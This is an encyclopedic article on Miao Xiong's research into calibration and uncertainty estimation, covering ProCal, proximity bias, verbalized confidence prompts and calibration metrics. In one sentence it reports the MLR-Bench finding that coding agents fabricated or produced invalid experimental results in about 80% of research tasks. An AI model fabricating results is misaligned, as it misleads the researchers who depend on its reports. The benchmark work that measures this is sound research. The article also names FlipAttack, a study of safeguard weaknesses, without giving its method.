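# Miao Xiong: Career and Research on Calibration and Uncertainty

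## Career, collaborators and field of research

Miao Xiong is a machine learning researcher who studies how far people can rely on the confidence that AI models attach to their answers. A model that labels a photograph or answers a question can also give a probability that its answer is correct, which is called its confidence. A doctor could use this confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check if it matched how often the model is right, but it often does not. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConfTuner* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, frequently report very high confidence in false answers. The wider field, uncertainty quantification, covers any method that attaches a measure of doubt to a model's output. Xiong worked first on image and text classifiers and, from 2023, mostly on language models.

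### Education and posts

According to a personal home page, Xiong double-majored in computer science and statistics as an undergraduate at Zhejiang University in China, then studied for a doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) under Bryan Hooi. The page gives no dates for either, but Xiong and Hooi's first joint paper appeared in 2021.

Hooi is an assistant professor of computer science. According to his staff profile at the National University of Singapore, he received his doctorate in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, after degrees in mathematics and computer science at Stanford. Much of his earlier research was on anomaly detection, the search for data points that do not fit the overall pattern. A paper he co-wrote on catching fraudsters who disguise themselves in networks won the best research paper award at KDD, a data mining conference, in 2016.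 His current project is on models that combine images and text, particularly their tendency to describe things that are not there.

Xiong states a broad research aim, "Trustworthy and Responsible AI", with a focus on large general-purpose models. Xiong lists two lines of work. The first is on language models and includes ways to reduce hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. The second is uncertainty estimation, in which Xiong includes calibration, failure prediction and the detection of inputs unlike a model's training data.

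In June 2024 Xiong announced a research internship at Apple. It led to at least one publication, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025). A footnote in the paper attributes Xiong's contribution to the internship and lists NUS as Xiong's affiliation.

Xiong's present role is unclear. The home page still listed Xiong as a PhD student in September 2025, but its newest entry, the Apple announcement, was fifteen months old, so the page may have been out of date. Affiliations on papers are better evidence, and the latest is NUS, in *ConfTuner*, which went online in August 2025. The computer science bibliography dblp listed no 2026 papers by Xiong as of 26 February 2026. A profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists NUS as an organisation but gives no position. No record of a finished thesis or a later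 job has been found.

### Publications

ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, has 19 entries under Xiong's name. Three are workshop versions of papers that also appeared at a main conference, which leaves 16 distinct works. The dblp database lists three more: one from 2021 on classifying heart signals, one from 2023 on detecting fake news, and the 2025 paper with Santilli. This brings the total to 19, or 18 if the Santilli paper is counted together with a 2024 workshop paper on the same question by nearly the same group.

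The table sorts these works by Xiong's position in the author list. It omits the papers from 2005 to 2019 that dblp lists under the same name, which cover subjects such as semantic search and wireless networks and appear to be by other people with that name.

| Year | Xiong as first author | Xiong as co-author |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none | Heart signals (CinC) |
| 2022 | When to trust a classifier (TMLR) | Probing classifiers for trustworthiness (ECCV) |
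| 2023 | Calibration and unusual inputs (NeurIPS, spotlight) | Agreement between models (ICML); mislabelled graph data (ICML); face recognition (CVPR); fake news (CIKM) |
| 2024 | Asking language models for their confidence (ICLR); efficient uncertainty quantification (NeurIPS workshop) | Hallucination (ICML); synthetic faces (NeurIPS); flaws in tests of uncertainty scores (NeurIPS workshop) |
| 2025 | none | Uncertainty in instruction-following (ICLR); model merging (ICML); weaknesses in safeguards (ICML); answer length and uncertainty scores (ACL); training models to state confidence (NeurIPS); AI research agents (NeurIPS) |

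NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main general conferences in machine learning, and TMLR is a journal in the same field. A "spotlight" is a distinction NeurIPS gives to a minority of accepted papers.

All four of Xiong's first-author papers are about uncertainty, while the co-authored ones cover a much wider range of topics. The first-author papers are therefore a better guide to Xiong's own research programme, although Xiong also shared the lead on two of the co-authored papers, which list Xiong as equal to the first author.

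### Collaborators

Hooi is a co-author on 13 of the 19 works. Three other researchers recur in the papers from his circle: Ailin Deng, who shares eight with Xiong, and Shen Li and Jiaying Wu, who share six each. Deng and Li both co-authored Xiong's first-author papers from 2022 and 2023, and Li also co-authored both papers on faces. Wu's papers with Xiong run from the 2023 calibration paper to *ConfTuner*, which trains language models to state their confidence more accurately. Deng also led two related studies of classifiers. One used self-supervised probing to judge when to trust a prediction, and the other used agreement between the internal representations of different models.

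Junxian He, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, worked with Xiong only on language models and related models. He co-wrote the ICLR 2024 study of how models state confidence, and two further papers with Shiqi Chen of City University of Hong Kong as first author. In one of these, *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (2024), Chen, Xiong and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination inside the model. Chen's and Xiong's names carry the same asterisk, which usually marks equal contribution. A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and they found that these states tend to show a sharper pattern of activity when the model goes on to answer correctly. The team scored sharpness using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and used the score to guide the choice of the next word. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions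 that commonly mislead people, rose by up to 8.6 points. The uncertainty signal in this method changes the model's answer, whereas in most of Xiong's papers it only accompanies the answer.

Xiong had different co-authors on the Apple papers. Both 2024 workshop papers and the ACL paper were written with Adam Goliński, Michael Kirchhof, Sinead Williamson and Andrea Santilli, who was also an intern at Apple. These three papers are about how to produce uncertainty scores for language models and how to test whether the scores work. Juyeon Heo, Christina Heinze-Deml and Jaya Narain worked with Xiong on the ICLR 2025 paper about instruction-following.

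### Work outside uncertainty

Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023) built *GraphCleaner*, a tool that finds wrongly labelled items in network-shaped datasets. On six such datasets, it beat the next best method by an average of 0.14 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. With Jianqing Xu and others, Xiong co-wrote one paper on compressing the combined knowledge of several face recognition models and another on generating synthetic faces as training data. In *Bring Reason to Vision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blended the weights of a model for images and text with those of a language model specialised in mathematics, in a ratio of nine to one and without further training. This raised the first model's score on one set of visual mathematics questions from 25.4 to 28.9. Xiong also co-wrote *FlipAttack* (2025), a study of weaknesses in model safeguards.

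*MLR-Bench*, a benchmark for AI agents that carry out machine learning research, is the side project closest to Xiong's main interest. Hui Chen and Xiong contributed equally to it. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) drew 201 open-ended research tasks from conference workshops and found that the coding agents of early 2025 produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases.

### How researchers measure confidence

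Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the condition as

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

where c is the confidence, and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model whose confidence runs above its accuracy is overconfident.

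The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, for instance 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. In each group the researcher takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

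The best possible ECE is zero. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one group, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is 0.3.

If the model had stated 60% confidence each time, the ECE would have been zero, but a user still could not have picked out the four wrong answers, because all ten would have the same confidence. Lin and colleagues note that a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though that confidence is useless for telling one answer from another.

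Failure prediction uses a model's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If six right and four wrong answers all have the same confidence, all 24 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5, whether that confidence is 90% or 60%.

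AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that gave 95% to its six right answers and 85% to its four wrong ones would score a perfect 1, although 85% is far too high for answers that are all false. Such a model would still be useful to someone who accepts every answer above 90% and sends the rest to a person, which Lin and colleagues call selective prediction. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the accepted answers, but fewer answers are accepted.

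The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all answers, and lower is better. For the model that always states 90%, each right answer costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. The average over six right and four wrong is 0.33. The three versions of the example compare as follows, with ECE computed over groups ten percentage points wide:

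| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten answers | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

No row is best on every measure, so a paper that reports only one of them can make a method look better than it is. The Brier score can also be hard to interpret by itself. Lin and colleagues cite a 1973 decomposition by Murphy that splits it into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. With six right out of ten, the accuracy term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model that always states 60% scores exactly 0.24. The one that states 90% has an added calibration penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, for a score of 0.33. The third model has a calibration penalty of about 0.29, and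 that is also its score, because its separation reward is 0.24, the largest possible, which cancels the accuracy term.

The Brier score also favors accurate statements of confidence. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model's stated confidence is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Li and colleagues based their training method on the Brier score because training a model to lower it does not encourage the model to overstate or understate its confidence.

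ECE has no such guarantee, and its value depends on how the researcher draws the groups. In the third row of the table, one wide group from 80% to 100% would give 0.31 instead of 0.37. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best. Errors within a group can also cancel out. If a model gives 200 answers at 80% confidence, and gets 90 of 100 right on ordinary inputs and 70 of 100 right on unusual ones, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, even though it is too cautious on the ordinary inputs and overconfident on the unusual ones. Xiong's NeurIPS 2023 paper is about this sort of bias.

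## When to trust a classifier's confidence

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible label, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the confidence. When the classifier mislabels an image, the same faulty computation produces both the answer and the confidence, so high confidence is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The methods in Xiong's papers from 2022 and 2023 use other evidence to adjust the confidence, without changing the trained classifier or its answers.

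The standard remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. An engineer picks the temperature that best fits a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 73%. The logits stay in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change. However, every input gets the same temperature, whether it is a typical photograph or a very strange one.

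### Three sources of further evidence

If a classifier labels a photograph "cat" but the most similar training photographs are mostly of dogs, the label is suspect. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a method named NeighborAgg. It finds an input's nearest training examples in every class and records how similar they are. A small neural network then combines these similarities with the classifier's probabilities into a trust score for the predicted label. The network learns from validation data how much weight to give each kind of evidence in each class. On one dataset the two sets of weights had a correlation of −0.90, so the network tended to give the classifier's output less weight in classes where it gave the neighbours more.

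NeighborAgg helped most with simple classifiers. For a logistic regression model that recognised letters, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.853. Trust Score, an older method that compares distances to neighbours by a fixed formula, reached 0.958, and NeighborAgg reached 0.991. Neighbours were poor evidence on credit card defaults, where Trust Score did worse than plain confidence (0.616 against 0.652). NeighborAgg scored 0.676 on that task, behind a rival method at 0.688. With image classifiers, NeighborAgg only slightly outperformed Trust Score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes (0.875 against 0.870), and tied with it on handwritten digits.

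Deng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, but Verify*, instead checked how well a classifier's internal features capture an image. They froze the network and trained one small extra layer on its features to recognise whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and another to recognise shifts in position. This training is self-supervised, meaning that the rotations and shifts provide the correct answers, so it needs no human labels. At test time the extra layers receive the original image, and the probability they give to "unchanged" is the new evidence for whether to trust the classifier. This probability tends to be low when the object is blurred or partly hidden, and the classifier is also wrong more often on such images.

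The team used this probability to set a separate temperature for each image. For one network on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 1.40 percentage points with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.75 with the new method. For failure prediction, adding the check to plain confidence raised AUROC from 0.906 to 0.921 for the same network, but lowered it from 0.863 to 0.855 for another network on a larger dataset. A version based on jigsaw puzzles did not work because the extra layer could not learn the puzzle well enough.

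A check that uses only the classifier's own features can fail if those features are unreliable. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023) therefore compared the classifier with a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. They ranked the training images by similarity to the input in each network and measured how well the two rankings agreed near the top. They used rankings because two networks can store the same image as lists of numbers with different lengths and coordinates, which makes comparing the lists directly meaningless. Classifiers were right more often on inputs with high agreement.

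Using two foundation models raised a convolutional network's AUROC from 0.942 to 0.981 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.778 to 0.928 on artificially corrupted versions of the same images. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, AUROC rose only from 0.862 to 0.864, and temperature scaling alone did almost as well. The team also found that foundation models trained on the same data give similar evidence even if their designs differ, so a second model helps more if it was trained on different data.

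### Proximity bias

These three papers deal mainly with failure prediction. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, returned to neighbours with a question about calibration: is a confidence of 80% equally reliable for common and unusual inputs? They measured how unusual an input is by its proximity:

proximity = exp(−average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours)

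The neighbours come from the validation set, and the distance is the straight-line distance between features in the network's second-to-last layer. The exponential scales proximity from 0 to 1. An average distance of 0 gives a proximity of 1, and an average distance of 2 gives 0.14. Inputs in sparse regions of the data, such as rare species or unusual camera angles, have low proximity.

A model has proximity bias if inputs with the same confidence differ in accuracy depending on their proximity. To be free of it, a model must satisfy

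Pr(right | confidence = p, proximity = d₁) = Pr(right | confidence = p, proximity = d₂)

for every confidence p and every pair of proximities. In practice models tend to be overconfident at low proximity. Their confidence does fall on unusual inputs, but their accuracy falls faster. The paper gives a hypothetical case from medicine: a dark-skinned patient has a 40% chance of skin cancer, but a model trained mostly on light skin reports 98% confidence that there is none.

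The team tested 504 publicly available ImageNet models. For each model, they sorted the images into five equal groups by proximity and kept the highest and lowest groups. They drew 10,000 images from each, paired every image with one of similar confidence from the other group, and discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. Any remaining difference in accuracy was very unlikely to come from a difference in confidence.

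Over 80% of the models showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If no model were biased, about 25 of the 504 tests would still pass that threshold by chance, so the team also applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires much stronger evidence from each test, and 72% of the models still passed. With thousands of images in each group, a gap of one or two percentage points can be significant, so these figures show that the bias is common but give little indication of its size.

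More accurate models tended to have more bias. Among the accurate models, transformers had more bias than convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers that also underlie language models. Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the bias, which is unsurprising because it doesn't use information about proximity. One possible cause of the bias is overfitting, when a model learns its training examples too closely. In the model the team examined, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on training data than on validation data at low proximity, but only 0.6 points higher at high proximity.

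### Measuring the hidden error

ECE can miss this bias because opposite errors at the same confidence cancel out. In the paper's example, a model gives 70% confidence to every input. It gets 50% right in the low-proximity half of the data and 90% right in the high-proximity half, so its ECE is 0.

The team's alternative, the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE), sorts answers by proximity as well as confidence before it takes the gaps. In the example this gives

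PIECE = ½ × |0.5 − 0.7| + ½ × |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2

PIECE is never lower than ECE. ECE's gap for each confidence group is the average of the gaps in that group's proximity subgroups, so positive and negative gaps cancel. PIECE prevents this by taking the absolute value of each subgroup's gap before averaging. The two are equal only if all the subgroups within each confidence group err in the same direction.

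*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), which proposes a rival method, points out that this inequality holds for any variable. Even sorting answers by a random number would give an error at least as large as ECE, so the inequality does not show that proximity is the right way to divide the data. The evidence that proximity matters comes from the test on 504 models.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that PIECE is also noisier than ECE because each group contains fewer answers. The standard version has 15 levels of confidence and 10 of proximity, which makes 150 groups. The ImageNet experiments used 25,000 test images, or about 167 per group. If a group of that size has a true accuracy of 80%, its measured accuracy will be off by about 2.5 points on average by chance alone. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore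 have a PIECE above zero, and small differences between methods mean little.

### ProCal: two ways to correct confidence

ProCal, the team's correction, has two versions. It takes a confidence and a proximity and returns a new confidence. The input confidence can be raw or the output of another calibration method.

Density-ratio calibration is for methods whose output varies smoothly, such as temperature scaling. It looks at how often a given combination of confidence c and proximity d occurs among right answers and among wrong ones, then applies Bayes' rule:

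Pr(right | c, d) = a × f(c, d | right) / [a × f(c, d | right) + (1 − a) × f(c, d | wrong)]

Here a is the model's overall accuracy on the validation set, and each f is a density, which measures how common the combination is. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and a combination is four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. The new confidence is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 4), or 50%. The team estimated the densities by placing a small smooth curve over each validation example and adding the curves. This is practical because there are only two dimensions, while a network's features can have a thousand or more.

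The other version, bin mean-shift, is for methods that give the same confidence to whole groups of inputs. It divides the validation set into bins by confidence and proximity and moves each confidence towards the accuracy of its bin:

new confidence = old confidence + λ × (bin accuracy − bin mean confidence)

With λ = 1 the shift closes the whole gap. Small bins give unreliable estimates of accuracy, so the team used λ = 0.5 in all its experiments. In the earlier example, the low-proximity half moves from 0.7 to 0.6 and the high-proximity half from 0.7 to 0.8. The effect on each measure can be worked out from the example's numbers:

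| λ | Confidence (low / high proximity) | ECE | PIECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The half correction improves every measure except ECE, which rises from 0 to 0.1 because the two errors now have different confidence levels and no longer cancel. A rise in ECE after this correction therefore does not always mean that the confidence estimates are worse.

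Xiong and colleagues also proved that, for a classifier with two labels and enough data, bin mean-shift with λ = 1 never raises the Brier score. It lowers the score by the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence in the bins, which is 0.2² = 0.04 in the example. At λ = 0.5, the same algebra gives three quarters of that reduction, or 0.03, as in the table.

### Gains and failures

The experiments covered image and text datasets, including some with rare classes and some whose test data differ from the validation data. The table shows selected results, with errors in percentage points before and after ProCal. Among the base methods, histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and multi-isotonic regression is a variant for many classes.

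| Data | Base method | ProCal version | ECE | PIECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2021 (species, many rare) | Raw confidence | Density-ratio | 4.85 → 0.78 | 4.91 → 1.51 |
| iNaturalist 2021 | Temperature scaling | Density-ratio | 2.03 → 0.70 | 2.34 → 1.43 |
| ImageNet, convolutional network | Temperature scaling | Density-ratio | 5.12 → 1.80 | 5.46 → 2.57 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics of questions) | Raw confidence | Density-ratio | 4.56 → 0.51 | 4.73 → 1.32 |
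| Yahoo Answers | Isotonic regression | Bin mean-shift | 0.64 → 0.84 | 2.08 → 1.75 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs), shifted test data | Isotonic regression | Bin mean-shift | 0.88 → 1.43 | 2.46 → 2.61 |
| ImageNet, transformer | Histogram binning | Bin mean-shift | 4.69 → 6.88 | 7.32 → 7.76 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | Multi-isotonic regression | Bin mean-shift | 0.28 → 1.22 | 4.24 → 2.73 |

Density-ratio calibration lowered ECE in every comparison in the paper's tables, often by more than half. Bin mean-shift was much less reliable. On Yahoo Answers and the drawings, it raised ECE but lowered PIECE, as in the worked example, so the higher ECE may partly reflect errors that previously canceled out. Such cancellation cannot explain the MultiNLI and histogram binning results, where both measures got worse. Isotonic regression and its variant also left little ECE to remove, so noise in small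 bins could easily outweigh the benefit.

ProCal added little computing time. A transformer took 5.60 milliseconds per image without it, 5.70 with bin mean-shift and 6.29 with density-ratio calibration. The choice of ten neighbours was not critical. Results were similar up to about 50 neighbours and got worse beyond that, as the neighbourhood became less local.

### Later tests and limits

ProCal is closely related to multicalibration, a fairness standard from 2018 that requires a model to be calibrated overall and within every subgroup that a chosen family of rules can pick out. Xiong and colleagues describe their method as a specific case in which proximity defines the subgroups. It is simple to apply because nobody has to list the groups in advance, but it offers no guarantee for any other grouping. Patients from a minority do not necessarily have low proximity in a network's features,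 and Xiong and colleagues did not measure calibration for demographic groups in their experiments.

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* presents the most direct challenge to ProCal. Its method reduces calibration to one yes-or-no question, whether the prediction is correct, and then applies standard techniques such as histogram binning. In a comparison that used the ProCal team's own code, this method had much better ECE than ProCal, and better PIECE for half of the models. The comparison comes from a competitor whose main goal was low ECE, but the PIECE result is harder to dismiss because PIECE is ProCal's own measure and the competing method has no information about proximity. The paper also notes that reducing proximity bias is not guaranteed to improve overall calibration.

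In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter solution to proximity bias. They object that density-based methods measure how crowded an input's surroundings are but ignore where the input lies. Two inputs in different sparse regions can have the same proximity, and ProCal would correct them in the same way. These methods also adjust only the confidence in the predicted label, although a doctor may need a reliable probability for a rare alternative diagnosis. Barbera and Perini's team instead trains a network to match all its probabilities to the label frequencies among nearby examples. This approach had the lowest average local error on all three datasets they tested, but they did not compare it with ProCal.

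Xiong's team acknowledges that ProCal also has practical limits. It needs a stored validation set while the model is in use so that it can look up each new input's neighbours. The features of 25,000 ImageNet images took up 229 megabytes, which is little for a server but could be too much for a small device. The method assumes that every input belongs to exactly one of a fixed list of classes (closed-set classification). The team left inputs with several labels, inputs from unknown classes and models that generate text or images to future work.

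## Asking language models how confident they are

A chatbot usually gives its users only text, without the probabilities an image classifier provides. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied how to get a usable confidence estimate from that text alone. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and its results cover the models of its time, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The team wanted black-box methods partly because companies were selling access to models such as GPT-4 without revealing the word probabilities that white-box methods use. These probabilities also mainly reflect how well each word follows the ones before it, not whether a statement is true. The paper gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specialised dataset, can teach a model to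 state its confidence, but many researchers can't afford it.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced verbalized confidence in 2022. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), they showed that a fine-tuned GPT-3 could express calibrated uncertainty in words, but they did not study how well a model does without such training. Katherine Tian and colleagues took up that question in 2023, at the same time as Xiong's team, and focused on prompts for models trained with human feedback. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense report in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that Tian's team found these models' stated confidence to be better calibrated than their word probabilities. This does not conflict with the overconfidence that Xiong's team found, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than word probabilities and still be poorly calibrated.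 Xiong's team borrowed one of Tian's prompts, tested a wider range of models and combined prompts with repeated sampling.

### Five ways to ask

The team compared five prompts, most of them inspired by how people judge their own certainty.

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Reason for trying it |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation | Baseline |
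| Chain of thought | Reason step by step, then give both | Understanding a problem better may help in judging the answer |
| Self-probing | Judge, in a separate chat, how likely a given answer is to be correct | People often spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own |
| Multi-step | Break the problem into steps and give a confidence for each | One doubtful step should lower the total |
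| Top-K | Give the K best guesses, each with a probability | Considering alternatives may reduce confidence in the first idea |

For the multi-step prompt, the overall confidence is the product of the step confidences:

C = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ

Four steps at 95% confidence each give an overall confidence of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Multiplying is valid only if each figure is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right.

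### Sampling and combining answers

A model that answers the same question differently each time is probably unsure, whatever confidence it states. The team collected several answers in three ways. The first, "self-random" sampling, repeats the prompt and relies on the randomness in how a model picks its words. The second paraphrases the question. The third, "misleading" sampling, adds a false hint, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer, on the theory that a confident model will ignore it.

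The simplest way to combine M sampled answers is Consistency, the share that agree with the chosen answer:

Consistency = (number of matching answers) / M

Avg-Conf also uses the stated confidences, as weights:

Avg-Conf = (sum of confidences of matching answers) / (sum of all confidences)

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question five times with 35, 35, 35, 40 and 42, and states confidences of 90, 95, 90, 80 and 85. Consistency gives 35 a confidence of 3/5, or 0.60. Avg-Conf gives (90 + 95 + 90) / 440, or 0.625. Halving all five confidences would not change this result, so Avg-Conf removes overconfidence that inflates every stated confidence by the same factor.

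Pair-Rank works with the top-K prompt and ignores the stated percentages. It uses only the order of the guesses, because the team expected a model to be better at ranking answers than at putting numbers on them. It gives every candidate answer a probability P and assumes that

Pr(u ranks above v) = P(u) / [P(u) + P(v)]

It then finds the probabilities that make the observed rankings most likely, by minimising the sum of −log Pr over all the ranked pairs. If there are two candidates and one ranks first in four of five samples, the likelihood is p⁴(1 − p), where p is the leading candidate's probability. This is highest at p = 0.8, so the leading candidate gets a confidence of 80%.

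### Overconfidence in the models of 2023

The eight datasets covered arithmetic, common sense, dates, counting, law and business ethics. With the vanilla prompt, most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. The table gives averages over all eight datasets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
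| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than the others, but its confidence scores still did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. Telling a model to be "confident" or "cautious" made little difference.

These figures are partly due to the vanilla prompt, which forbade explanations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got 28% right with that prompt and 80% with chain of thought. Its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. The model's stated confidence stayed high while its accuracy rose closer to that level, so the lower ECE does not show that the model had become better at judging its own answers.

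With chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the GSM8K questions correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. But because every answer had the same confidence, the AUROC was 0.5, and the confidence scores did not help identify the wrong answers.

### Which methods helped

No prompt was best in every case. Top-K did best on GPT-3.5, and self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. Top-K can also lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 got only 22.8% of the GSM8K questions right with Top-K, compared with 80% with chain of thought.

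Repeated sampling improved failure prediction more. Combining five self-random samples by Consistency raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927. The gain was largest on GSM8K; the average over the other four datasets in that test rose from 0.56 to 0.68. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, the gain was only 0.01. Paraphrasing raised the ECE on GSM8K from 0.10 to 0.35.

The paper's summary of the aggregation methods is more favourable than its data. It describes Pair-Rank as reducing average ECE to as low as 0.028, but that figure is for a single dataset, on sports. Pair-Rank's mean over the six datasets was 0.069, still the lowest of the three methods. The paper recommends Avg-Conf for failure prediction, and it had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets. But on GSM8K it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and this lowered its mean to 0.669, slightly below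 Pair-Rank's 0.676. The printed mean ECE for Avg-Conf, 0.148, appears to be a mistake, since the six figures in its row average 0.115. The corrected mean would put Avg-Conf slightly ahead of Consistency, at 0.120, rather than behind it.

Xiong and colleagues also describe the gap between black-box methods and white-box methods, which use the model's word probabilities, as narrow, with AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the white-box score is nearly five times as far above chance as the black-box score. On GSM8K with the top-K prompt, stated confidence scored 0.54 and the best white-box method scored 0.71. They made the comparison only on GPT-3, which had the worst stated confidence of the five models. The results therefore do not show that word probabilities would add little for other models.

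The team recommends the top-K prompt with self-random sampling, followed by Pair-Rank if the exact probabilities matter or Avg-Conf if the aim is to catch errors. With five samples, this takes five times as many model calls as asking once. The team still found the methods unsatisfactory, because even the best ones had trouble identifying wrong answers, particularly on questions that need professional knowledge. On law questions, no aggregation method brought GPT-4's AUROC above 0.68. The experiments covered only questions with a single correct answer, not tasks such as summarising a document.

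### Newer models

Overconfidence has persisted on average, but it now varies widely between models and tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years, which the team checked against official life tables. For a margin of one year, the average confidence was 34% and the true chance about 10%. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Confidence changed with difficulty, but too little, much like that of the classifiers in Xiong's 2023 work on unusual inputs.

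Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. They also rounded to a multiple of five in 61% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same base models. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, though the exact count is uncertain because the paper prints identical results for two of the reasoning models, probably by mistake. On trivia questions, one reasoning model had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, although their accuracy was almost the same. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.782 compared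 with 0.769. Calibration got worse when the team removed reasoning steps such as considering alternatives and backtracking, which fits the idea behind the top-K prompt. However, the model rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal. This ranking partly reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

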